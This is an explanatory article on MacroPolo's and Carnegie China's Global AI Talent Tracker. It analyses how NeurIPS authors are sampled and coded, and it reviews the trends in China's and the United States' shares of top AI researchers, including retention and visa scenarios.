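# MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker and China's share of top AI researchers

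## What is the Global AI Talent Tracker, and how does it count researchers?

The Global AI Talent Tracker is a series of studies of where leading artificial intelligence researchers earned their degrees and where they now work. It samples researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large, selective annual AI conference. The series has three editions, and news reports on China's share of the world's top AI researchers often draw on them.

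The first two came from MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute, an organization concerned with US-China relations that the former US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson founded in 2011. Matt Sheehan, then a fellow at MacroPolo, and Ishan Banerjee wrote the 2020 edition, which the Paulson Institute (2020) launched on June 9 of that year. The update, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), appeared while Damien Ma was managing director. MacroPolo ceased operations in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then took up the series, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the third edition there on September 23, 2026, under the title Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

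| Edition | Conference | Accepted papers | Authors sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 edition | NeurIPS 2019 | 1,428 | 675 |
| 2023 edition | NeurIPS 2022 | 2,671 | no figure in MacroPolo's overview |
| 2026 Carnegie edition | NeurIPS 2025 | 5,823 | more than 10,000 |

Damien Ma explained the reasoning behind the project in *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. An AI industry needs computing power, data and highly trained people, and Ma thought nobody had studied the people closely. A prestigious conference made it possible to study them because its papers list each author's name and employer.

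### The counts of 2017 to 2019

There were earlier counts of conference authors by country. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI policy, examined the oral presentations at NeurIPS 2017, the small set of papers whose authors give a talk. Ding found that 14 percent of those authors were of Chinese origin and 1 percent worked at Chinese institutions. Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo did the same for NeurIPS 2018. Of the 113 authors with oral papers, ten were Chinese-born, and all ten either worked at a US institution or were about to.

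Sheehan cited both counts in MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) and extended the analysis to the 3,824 authors whose papers the conference had accepted without an oral slot. Of these, 1,087 had Chinese surnames. Sheehan researched a random sample of 69 from the 1,087 and estimated that about 955 of the 3,824, or a quarter, were Chinese-born. Of the Chinese-born authors, 59 percent were at US institutions and 33 percent at Chinese ones.

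Sheehan put the margin of error at 7.8 points. That fits the step from surnames to origins, but the split between countries is based on only the 60 or so people in the sample who turned out to be Chinese-born, so the usual formula gives the 59 percent figure a margin of about 12 points. The estimate of how many stayed after an American graduate degree was based on 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed, and Sheehan gave it a margin of 22 points.

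Two months later, Joy Dantong Ma extended the count back to 2009 in MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019). She found that the number of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. Over that period they made up roughly 2,800 of 15,616 authors, and about three-quarters of the 2,800 were working outside China by 2019.

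### From a stack of papers to a national share

For the 2020 edition, MacroPolo dropped the surname filter and sampled authors of every origin, so that one dataset could cover countries such as India and Germany as well as China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe the procedure in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* The team drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS 2019 accepted and listed the 675 people who wrote them. Using LinkedIn and personal or academic websites, they recorded each person's undergraduate university, graduate university and 2019 affiliation, and the country of each. They also noted where employers with laboratories in several countries had their headquarters.

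Each edition of the tracker records researchers' affiliations at one point in time. For example, Yang Zhilin, one of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate. He therefore has a Chinese origin and an American affiliation in the 2019 data. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, so a new count would list his affiliation as Chinese.

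MacroPolo used these rows to compute three percentages that are easy to confuse. The origin share is the percentage of all sampled researchers who took their undergraduate degree in a given country; for China in 2019 it was 29 percent. The workplace share is the percentage of all sampled researchers who work or study in a country; for China it was 10.6 percent, according to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). The retention rate covers only the researchers who originated in a country and is the percentage of them who now work there; for China it was 34 percent.

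A simple identity ties them together:

workplace share = origin share × retention rate + researchers who came from elsewhere

Sheehan and Zhuang place 37 percent of Chinese-origin researchers at Chinese institutions, which makes the first term 0.29 × 0.37, or 10.7 percent. Allowing for rounding, that is all of China's workplace share, so hardly anyone at a Chinese institution in the sample had studied elsewhere as an undergraduate. The identity also means that China's workplace share can rise simply because more of the authors studied in China as undergraduates, even if individual researchers make the same choices as before.

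Because the tracker samples papers rather than people, it is more likely to include prolific authors. Each paper had about a 12 percent chance of selection, so an author with one paper had the same chance of being included. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists the roboticist Sergey Levine with twelve papers at that conference, which gave him a nearly 80 percent chance. If prolific authors were more concentrated in the United States than other authors, the American share comes out a little high.

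MacroPolo kept NeurIPS as its sample for the 2023 edition so that the results would be comparable with the previous edition's. Its overview gives the number of accepted papers but not how many authors it looked up, and Ma and Yang describe the earlier random sample only as "much smaller" than their own. For the 2026 Carnegie edition, they used AI tools to handle more than 10,000 authors, 40 percent of the 25,677 at the conference.

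The rankings of universities and companies use a different unit. A note to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a set of charts on Europe, Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, explains that they are based on a "fractional count of authors". Generally, this means that each paper carries one unit of credit, which its authors share. ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker* (2024), a separate project of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives an example. If a paper has five authors, each receives 20 percent, and an author who lists two institutions passes 10 percent to each. ASPI's rule may differ in detail from MacroPolo's, but all such schemes are meant to prevent a laboratory from getting more credit for a paper by putting more names on it.

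### Coding rules that move the results

The tracker defines origin by the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree, not by nationality, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California counts as American. In the 2019 forerunner, Sheehan used the location of the researcher's high school where it was available, and warned that relying on college would somewhat undercount Chinese researchers. The college rule probably also raises the retention rate, because people who left China at eighteen are not counted as Chinese in origin.

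The tracker counts graduate students as working where they study, which matters because there are so many of them. MacroPolo estimated in 2020 that sending home all international students would cut the number of top-tier students in the United States by more than 60 percent and the number of all top-tier researchers there by nearly 20 percent. These figures imply that students were close to a third of everyone counted in the United States. A student from Nanjing doing a doctorate at Stanford therefore adds to the American workplace share before taking a job there, while one who stays in Nanjing for the doctorate counts as retained by China even if no foreign employer has yet made an offer.

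Researchers at a foreign-owned laboratory can be counted by the location of the parent company's headquarters or by the location of the laboratory. Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing and its parent company is in Washington State, so its staff work for an American institution under the headquarters rule but work in China under the location rule. In the 2020 edition, MacroPolo used headquarters to measure the make-up of the workforce at US institutions and location to measure where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up.

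In the 2020 data, 34 percent of Chinese-origin researchers were in China by location and 37 percent were at Chinese institutions, although the example suggests that the location rule should give China the higher figure. On a base of about 180 researchers, the gap is five or six people. It could come from Chinese companies' laboratories abroad or from the treatment of Hong Kong, whose institutions Sheehan had counted as Chinese in 2019. A three-point difference between two published retention figures can therefore come from the counting rule alone.

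### What "top 20 percent" means

MacroPolo calls researchers with accepted papers "top-tier" and equates them with roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. It takes that figure from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6 percent in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. But the acceptance rate is a percentage of submitted papers, and converting it into a percentile of researchers would require knowing how many AI researchers there are and ranking them. MacroPolo did neither.

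The share of submitting researchers who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2019 was higher than the share of submitted papers that were accepted. The blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) quotes a figure of 15,920 submitting researchers from MacroPolo's original 2020 page. It puts the number with an accepted paper at about 5,000, or nearly a third. A paper has several authors and an author may submit several papers, so one acceptance can give a whole group of researchers an accepted paper. Many AI researchers never submit to NeurIPS, and both numbers exclude them.

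Acceptance depends partly on chance. In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 203 of them, or 23 percent. Pure chance would have produced disagreement on about 35 percent, so reviewers do filter for something. Still, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (50.6 percent), and NeurIPS (2021) noted a nearly identical result from a smaller trial in 2014. This kind of luck should affect authors from every country alike, so it matters less for national shares, but it makes "top 20 percent" a poor description of any one person in the sample.

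MacroPolo's narrower group, the "most elite" or top 2 percent, consists of authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. For NeurIPS 2019, Paper Copilot lists 36 oral papers among 1,427 accepted and 6,743 submitted. Oral papers were thus 2.5 percent of accepted papers but only 0.5 percent of submissions, which are the base for the 20 percent figure. Sheehan had called the same kind of group the top 1 percent a year earlier. At about four authors per paper, the 2019 elite was perhaps 140 people, so a few of them changing jobs would visibly alter a country's share.

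The conference has also grown, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022, 3,540 in 2023 according to NeurIPS (2023), and 5,823 in 2025. The tracker's label therefore covers about four times as many papers in the third edition as in the first, and the number of authors has grown somewhat more because the average paper now has more of them. If the worldwide field grew at the same pace, the label covers the same share of researchers as before, but if the field grew more slowly, the label is now less selective. Either way, a country's share can fall while its number of authors rises steeply, so a falling share is not by itself evidence that researchers are leaving.

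### How large the sampling error is

The standard 95 percent margin for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a margin of 3.4 points for China's 29 percent origin share among 675 people, or a range of roughly 26 to 32 percent. The true margin is wider because MacroPolo sampled papers and included every author on them. Co-authors often work in the same laboratory and went to the same universities, so they provide less information than the same number of researchers chosen independently. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of authors per paper (3.9 here) and ρ measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, which is a guess, the margin becomes about 4.7 points. In the extreme case, where all co-authors on each paper share one origin, the sample would be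 only about as informative as 175 independently chosen researchers, one for each paper, and the margin would be 6.7 points.

China's origin share rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, an increase of 18 points, which is larger than any of these margins of error. If the 2022 sample had been as small as the 2019 sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points before the correction for co-authors.

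Retention rates are much less precise. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the 2019 sample included exactly 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions, or 56 percent of the Chinese-origin group, which puts the group at about 180. In a group that size, a retention rate of 34 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from 27 to 41 percent, again before any correction for co-authors. The problem is worse for smaller countries. MacroPolo itself warned that its sample included fewer than 35 people from the Middle East, and at that size a share of 50 percent has a margin of 17 points.

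The 2026 Carnegie edition covers more than 10,000 people, so the margins of error for its main shares are about 1 percentage point. Other errors do not shrink as the sample grows, and AI-assisted lookup could add to them. A tool may attach the wrong résumé to a common name or find nothing for people who keep no public profile. Sheehan had the second problem in 2019, when he searched by hand and had to exclude some authors at Chinese institutions because he could not find their undergraduate records.

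The 2020 edition seems to have the same gap. It gives a group of 180 people as 29 percent, which implies a total of about 620 rather than 675, so the percentages may leave out about fifty authors whose first degree the team could not establish. Such omissions bias the results if they are more common for some countries than for others. Suppose 57 percent of authors have a Chinese first degree, and the search fails for one in ten of them but for nobody else. The published share would then be 54 percent. That error is nearly three times the sampling margin, and looking up another 10,000 authors in the same way would not reduce it.

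## What did the 2020 and 2023 editions find?

Between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, the share of sampled researchers who came from China rose to nearly half, and the share working there more than doubled. The largest share still worked at US institutions, but the US lead over China fell from 48 percentage points to 14.

| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 29% | 47% |
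| American origin | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| American origin, among those at US institutions | 31% | 37% |
| Chinese origin, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| Working outside their country of origin | 53% or 55% | 42% |

### Undergraduate origin

China's origin share rose by 18 points, while the American share fell from 20 to 18 percent and South Korea's stayed at 2 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. A two-point change is within the sampling error, so the American share may not have changed. The combined share of countries other than China and the United States fell from 51 to 35 percent, which accounts for most of China's gain.

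A post on the economics site Econlib reproduces the 2019 list, with 18 percent for Europe, 5 for Canada, 4 for the United Kingdom and 3 each for Iran and Israel. It gives China and India a combined 37 percent, which leaves about 8 percent for India. State of European Tech's *Where do top-tier AI researchers come from?* (2020) gives Europe 22 percent from the same data because the list counts the United Kingdom separately from Europe.

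For 2022, MacroPolo reported relative declines for India and Canada. The conference accepted 87 percent more papers that year than in 2019, so India's share would have had to drop from 8 percent to nearly 4 percent before the number of Indian-origin authors fell.

Ruihan Huang, a lead author of the 2023 edition, linked China's rise to the expansion of AI teaching at its universities. Huang told MIT Technology Review that China now had some 2,000 AI majors (*Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool*, 2024). But these majors can explain little of the increase up to 2022. *争夺AI人才,各国出了哪些招?* (Li, Qing and colleagues, Global Times, 2024) dates the new programs from 2018 onward, and a student who started a four-year degree that year finished it in 2022. Most of the Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2022 must have entered university earlier and studied something else, presumably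 computer science, mathematics or engineering.

### Graduate study

In the 2020 edition, MacroPolo found that 88 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers who had completed graduate study in the United States stayed to work there, while 10 percent went back to China. The published results for 2022 don't give a separate figure for Chinese-origin researchers, only that about 80 percent of researchers with an American graduate degree stayed. MIT Technology Review applies that figure to everyone with such a degree, whereas the Economist article *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins* applies it to non-Americans with American doctorates. Both groups include researchers who are not of Chinese origin, so the two percentages do not show that Chinese graduates became less likely to stay.

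Another pair of figures in the Economist article allows a rough estimate of the return rate for Chinese graduates. Of the non-American researchers with American doctorates, 4 percent went to China in 2019 and 8 percent in 2022. If nearly all of those who went were Chinese in origin, dividing these percentages by the Chinese share of the group gives the return rate. In 2019, people of Chinese origin made up 27 of every 69 foreign-origin researchers at US institutions, or 39 percent, which gives a return rate of about 10 percent and agrees with MacroPolo's own figure. In 2022, they made up 38 of every 63, or 60 percent, which gives about 13 percent.

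That figure may be too low. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) uses the same MacroPolo data and reports that 6.7 percent of people with American doctorates work in China. If that group includes Americans, the same method gives a return rate of about 18 percent for Chinese graduates in 2022. Either way, the rate probably rose after 2019, but most of these graduates still did not return to China.

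Graduates of Chinese doctoral programs moved even less, with about 91 percent working in China in 2022 and fewer than 4 percent in the United States. China's growing output of researchers therefore adds most to its share of working researchers when they also do their doctorates in China. But Li and colleagues report that over a third of those with a Chinese first degree went to the United States for graduate school.

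American universities also still trained more of these researchers than Chinese ones did. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated this from the researchers working in China, of whom 75.2 percent had a Chinese doctorate and 10.7 percent an American one. It divided each figure by the share of all researchers with that country's doctorate who worked in China, which was 90.7 percent for Chinese doctorates and 6.74 percent for American ones. For every 100 researchers in China, there were therefore about 83 people worldwide with Chinese doctorates (75.2 / 0.907) and about 159 with American ones (10.7 / 0.0674), a ratio of 1.9 to 1 in favor of American universities.

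### Workplace

The American workplace share fell from 59 to 42 percent and China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. In 2019 Europe had 10 percent, Canada 6 and the United Kingdom 4, and MacroPolo reported slight gains by 2022 for the United Kingdom, South Korea and continental Europe. These shares are based on where the employer is headquartered. MacroPolo found that most top-tier researchers in Europe outside academia work for American companies, for example at Google's DeepMind in London or its laboratory in Zurich, so they count toward the American share.

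If the number of authors grew at the same rate as the number of papers, the number at US institutions still rose by about a third between the two conferences, while the number at Chinese institutions rose nearly fivefold.

The make-up of the American group changed as well. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, reads the values off MacroPolo's charts. People of American origin went from 31 to 37 percent of researchers at US institutions, and people of Chinese origin from 27 to 38 percent. Together they went from 58 to 75 percent. ITIF treats this as growing American dependence on Chinese researchers, but the percentages have a shrinking base, and multiplying them by the American workplace share gives a different picture:

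- Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions were 16 percent of the worldwide sample in 2019 (0.27 × 59) and 16 percent in 2022 (0.38 × 42).
- American-origin researchers at US institutions went from about 18 to about 16 percent of the sample.
- Researchers from all other countries at US institutions went from about 25 to about 10 percent.

So researchers from third countries account for about 14 of the 17 percentage points that the United States lost. In 2019 this group included Europeans and Indians, who each made up 11 percent of researchers at US institutions. The group probably shrank in absolute numbers too, by perhaps a fifth, while the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States nearly doubled.

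MacroPolo's ranking of the 25 leading institutions shifted from the United States toward China, as the workplace shares did. The Council of Economic Advisers counts 18 American institutions on the 2019 list and 15 on the 2022 list, while the number of Chinese institutions rose from two to six. The Chinese newcomers were three universities and the telecommunications company Huawei.

### The most elite researchers

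The United States remained further ahead among the most elite researchers, those with oral papers. Its share by origin fell from 35 to 28 percent, while China's rose from 10 to 26 percent. India had 7 percent in 2022. By workplace, the United States' share fell from 65 to 57 percent, and China ranked second in 2022 with 12 percent.

China's 2019 share is uncertain because MacroPolo's chart for that year lists only the leading countries, and China was not in the top five. ITIF infers that the share was below 8 percent, so the 4-point increase it reports is a minimum. The Council of Economic Advisers calls the 2019 share "vanishingly small".

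MIT Technology Review gives the correct figures for where elite researchers came from, but confuses them with the larger top-tier group when reporting where they worked. After describing elite researchers, its article says that the American share fell from almost three-fifths to two-fifths and that 28 percent of top researchers worked in China. Those figures are for all top-tier researchers. China's share of elite researchers was less than half of that 28 percent.

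In 2022, 26 percent of elite researchers came from China but only 12 percent worked there. Even if everyone in that 12 percent was from China, more than half of China's elite researchers worked abroad. The share of elite researchers working in the United States fell from 65 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2022. If the 2022 elite group was as small as the 2019 one, the margin of error on that change is about 11 points, so the fall could be chance. The share from China rose by 16 points, against a margin of about 9, so that increase is less likely to be chance.

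### Working abroad, and the case of India

The 2020 edition reported that 53 percent of the researchers in its sample worked outside their country of origin. The 2023 edition gave 42 percent and reported a fall of 13 points, which implies that the 2019 figure was 55 percent, not 53. MacroPolo did not explain this discrepancy, which could come from a revision of the 2019 data or a change in how it treated foreign laboratories. The fall is either 11 or 13 points, depending on which 2019 figure is used.

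The Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest AI* (2024), the press release for the 2023 edition, presents the fall in the share of researchers working abroad, from 53 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, as a general trend toward staying home. The change in researchers' origins does not explain the fall. In 2019, 66 percent of Chinese-origin researchers and about 10 percent of American-origin researchers worked abroad, and the 53 percent total implies a rate of about 62 percent for everyone else. Applying those rates to the 2022 origins gives 55 percent working abroad, far more than the measured 42 percent, so researchers' choices, or the options open to them, changed.

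MacroPolo's other example is India. In 2019 nearly all Indian-origin researchers worked abroad, about four-fifths of them at US institutions if India's origin share was 8 percent. By 2022 one-fifth worked in India. That is a noticeable change, but if the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one, that fifth was at most ten people, and the margin of error on the share is at least 11 percentage points.

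Changes in other countries were mixed. Germany and France kept more of the researchers they had educated, while Japan and Singapore had the worst retention in the Asia-Pacific region. Several of these national samples were even smaller than India's.

### The three visa hypotheticals

When the 2020 edition appeared, American policymakers were considering whether to suspend Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the country for one to three years after they graduate. Another proposal would have banned visas for Chinese graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. MacroPolo used its 2019 data to calculate how three measures more drastic than these would affect the American lead.

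If the United States revoked the visas of all international students, who made up more than 60 percent of its top-tier students, China and India would receive the most returnees. If it revoked only Chinese students' visas, it would lose 32 percent of its top-tier students, and the number in China would more than triple. For that to happen, the United States must have had more than twice as many top-tier Chinese students as China had top-tier students. Students were about a third of the top-tier researchers in the United States, so the country would lose about a tenth of those researchers.

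The most extreme measure would also cover people with jobs and permanent status, and would expel every researcher of Chinese origin. MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China. In terms of workplace shares:

United States: 59 × (1 − 0.29) = 41.9 percent

China: 11 + (59 × 0.29) = 28.1 percent

All three calculations assume that everyone affected returns to their country of origin, though some would surely go elsewhere. In 2019, 34 percent of Chinese-origin researchers were in China and about 10 percent were in third countries. If those expelled from the United States had split between China and third countries in the same proportion, China would have had about 24 percent of the world's top-tier researchers instead of 28 percent.

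The shares under the full expulsion are almost exactly the 42 and 28 percent that MacroPolo measured in 2022. The match is a coincidence, since no expulsion had taken place and MacroPolo was not making a forecast. It is also slightly less close now that the Carnegie Endowment has restated the 2022 shares as 46 and 27 percent.

Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions made up about 16 percent of the worldwide sample in both 2019 and 2022, whereas expulsion would have left none. Expulsion would also have left China's origin share at 29 percent, since it only moves people already in the sample. That share actually rose by 18 points, and China's workplace share rose by almost as much, mainly because many more researchers at Chinese institutions had papers accepted. The United States would have lost 29 percent of its researchers through expulsion, but by 2022 it had about a third more than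 in 2019.

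## Are more Chinese researchers staying in China?

Among NeurIPS authors who earned their first degree in China, the share working there rose from about a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's retention rate | 34% by location, 37% by institution | 57% | 69% |
| China's origin share | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| China's workplace share | 11% | 27% | 41% |
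| American workplace share | 59% | 46% | 34% |

The 2022 retention rate comes from the 2026 Carnegie edition. MacroPolo said in 2023 that more Chinese-origin researchers were staying in China but, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out, gave no figure. It is unclear whether the later rates use the location rule or the institution rule, so the rise since 2019 is between 32 and 35 points. The increases before and after 2022 are both larger than the sampling error, even if the 2022 sample was as small as the 2019 one.

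### The 2026 Carnegie edition

For the 2026 Carnegie edition, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers fill in their own education and jobs. Ma and Yang processed these entries with AI coding tools, and people checked the results.

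According to the Carnegie Endowment, 57 percent of top AI researchers come from China and 13 percent from the United States. China has also overtaken the United States in the share of these researchers who work there, 41 percent to 34 percent. Peking University replaced Google as the top-ranked institution, followed by Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST.

China's retention rate of 69 percent is now higher than Europe's (60 percent) but lower than South Korea's (77 percent) and the United States' (89 percent). The American rate is not quite comparable with the others, because it includes foreigners who came to the United States for college and stayed.

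The new edition also revises the 2023 edition's workplace shares for 2022, from 42 to 46 percent for the United States and from 28 to 27 percent for China. Counting employers by location instead of headquarters would probably have lowered the American share and raised China's, because American companies have laboratories in Europe and Beijing. Dropping people with no known employer doesn't explain the revisions either, since that would raise both shares. Ma and Yang may have looked some people up again or classified them differently, but that is a guess.

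The restatement changes the American decline more than China's gain. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that, in the restated figures, the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent and China's rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. With the original 2022 figures, the American share falls 8 points instead of 12, and China's still rises about 13.

### The Economist's lower count

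The Economist counted NeurIPS 2025 authors itself and found that 51 percent were of Chinese origin, according to a November 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng. That is six points below Carnegie's figure. Nine of the authors' ten most common undergraduate universities were Chinese. Tsinghua had taught 4 percent of the authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT, the leading American university.

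The two counts agree on retention. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that in The Economist's data, nearly 70 percent of researchers with a Chinese first degree remained in China, more than double the 2019 share. That 2019 share must be the 34 percent figure rather than 37, since twice 37 is 74. City AM puts China's workplace share at 37 percent, below Carnegie's 41, and the lower origin share is enough to explain the difference.

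Sampling error could produce a six-point gap only if The Economist had looked up a few hundred people at most. A more likely cause is that some authors are easier to trace than others. Carnegie's sample includes only people with full career histories, about 40 percent of all authors. If 51 percent of all authors were of Chinese origin, Carnegie would still get 57 percent by tracing 45 percent of them and 35 percent of everyone else.

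A difference of that size is plausible. Students may be more likely than professors to list their first degree because it is recent, and City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still students, compared with around 30 percent in the West. The two counts may also have treated Hong Kong differently.

MacroPolo used a random sample, so if Carnegie's sample does lean this way, part of the 11-point rise in China's origin share since 2022 comes from the change in method. The retention rate seems more reliable because two separate counts came to about 70 percent.

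### How much of China's gain comes from staying

Multiplying China's origin share by its retention rate gives the researchers who both studied and work in China, as a percentage of all authors:

- 2019: 0.29 × 0.34 = 10 percent
- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26 percent
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39 percent

The origin share and retention each account for about half of each rise, if the change in one is multiplied by the average of the other. Between 2019 and 2022, the origin share rose 17 points while retention averaged 45.5 percent, which contributes 7.7 points. Retention rose 23 points while the origin share averaged 37.5 percent, which contributes 8.6 points. The same calculation for 2022 to 2025 gives 6.9 points from origin and 6.2 from retention.

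The even split in the second period depends on using Carnegie's origin share. With The Economist's figures for 2025 instead, the home-grown group is 36 percent of all authors, and retention accounts for about two-thirds of the increase since 2022.

The share of authors in China would have grown even if China's graduates had been no more likely to stay than in 2019. They made up 57 percent of all authors, so if only 34 percent had stayed, as in 2019, 19 percent of all authors would have been in China, nearly twice the 2019 figure.

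Chinese-origin researchers working abroad made up 19 percent of all conference authors in 2019, 20 percent in 2022 and 18 percent in 2025. Because that share hardly changed, nearly all the growth in Chinese-origin researchers' overall share came from those at institutions in China.

The number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad still grew because the conference got bigger. If the samples represent all authors, and the conference had about 5,000 authors in 2019, the group abroad rose from roughly 950 people to 4,500, while the group in China rose from about 500 to about 10,000.

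This makes it easy to misread one of Carnegie's findings. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports Ma as noting that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased. The increase was in the share of US-based researchers who are of Chinese origin, which was 38 percent in 2022 and, with the 4-point rise that Carnegie reports, about 42 percent in 2025.

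The share of Chinese-origin researchers who choose the United States went down. It was 56 percent in 2019. For the later years it follows from the other figures:

2022: 0.38 × 46 / 46 = 38 percent

2025: 0.42 × 34 / 57 = 25 percent

Both trends can hold at once because the American workplace share shrank while China's origin share grew.

### The hundred researchers who were already in the United States

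Given the steep rise in retention, Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether Chinese researchers had been leaving American jobs in large numbers. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

Of the 87 researchers, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or postdoctoral positions. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan calls the American record "honestly quite surprising". A sample of 100 is small, but the true share who went back to China is unlikely to be above 17 percent.

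The ten who returned matter more than one would expect of such a small group. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, founded startups. Two took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

Returns on this scale can explain only a small part of the rise in retention. The 2019 sample had about 180 people of Chinese origin, of whom about 67 were at Chinese institutions. If the ten returnees were the only ones who moved, that group's retention rate would have risen from 37 to 43 percent. The 2025 rate was 69 percent, so most of the increase must have come from people who were not yet publishing at NeurIPS in 2019.

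The conference had perhaps 1,450 Chinese-origin authors in 2019 and 14,600 in 2025. Even if every 2019 author had a paper there again in 2025, nine in ten of the 2025 group would be new.

Most of the newcomers seem never to have left China, though some could have gone abroad for a doctorate and come back. City AM reports that around three-fifths of those with a Chinese first degree continued their studies in China. In 2022, 91 percent of graduates of Chinese doctoral programs stayed in the country. If the same share of this group stayed, they account for about 55 percentage points of the 70 percent retention rate. Returnees and people who went straight into a job would account for the other 15.

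A study of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, found a high return rate, but it is weak evidence against the finding that few people go back. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that 70.3 percent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States had returned. But anyone who contributes to a Chinese company's research is likely to live in China, so a high return rate was almost certain in this sample. The study is better evidence on how much of DeepSeek's expertise comes from American training. The 80 researchers with any US affiliation were the most accomplished group in the study, with an average of 4,108 citations each.

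### What "30 to 1" counts

Carnegie gives the "balance of talent flows" between the United States and China as 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. News reports have treated this ratio as a count of moves between the two countries. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) compares 30 Chinese researchers in the United States with one in China who "made the opposite journey", and IANS refers to a "reverse move".

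The ratio compares the number of people with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States in 2025 with the number with an American first degree who worked in China that year. Some of the first group arrived in the United States decades ago. The second group may include Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then moved home. The ratio leaves out returnees with Chinese first degrees, such as Yang Zhilin, who went to Pittsburgh and came back, so it can't show whether returns are rising.

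The fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 probably means little. Carnegie's 2025 sample had about 1,470 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, which implies about 50 American-origin researchers in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller. If it had about 800 people, a ratio of 46 to 1 means roughly 140 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and three American-origin researchers in China. A fourth American-origin researcher in China would have made the ratio 35 to 1.

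Carnegie's net figures, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, also describe where people are. The ifeng article gives the exact sample as 10,280 people. Subtracting each country's origin share from its workplace share and multiplying by that total comes close to both numbers:

United States: (0.342 − 0.13) × 10,280 = +2,179

China: (0.406 − 0.57) × 10,280 = −1,686

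Rounding the origin shares to whole percentages could account for the small differences. China's net loss of 1,729 researchers in the 2025 edition includes people who left in earlier years. Kaiming He, for example, studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and is now a professor at MIT. Any edition that samples him at MIT counts him in China's net loss, however long ago he moved. The net loss was 18 percent of the sample in 2019, 19 percent in 2022 and 16 percent in 2025.

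### Why more of them stay

Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese researchers are staying because graduates can find work more easily in China's booming AI industry and American visa rules make it harder for them to leave. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Ma called the industry "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Stan adds that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. Sheehan and Zhuang also mention the pandemic.

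The timing fits the visa explanation. Restrictions and proposed restrictions on Chinese students began in 2018, and applicants faced long delays. In June 2020 a presidential proclamation suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. Someone who gave up on an American doctorate that year and started one in China could have had a NeurIPS paper by 2022 and would very likely be publishing by 2025. The $103,265 fee on new H-1B work visas that Stan mentions cannot have contributed, because it was still a proposal in September 2026.

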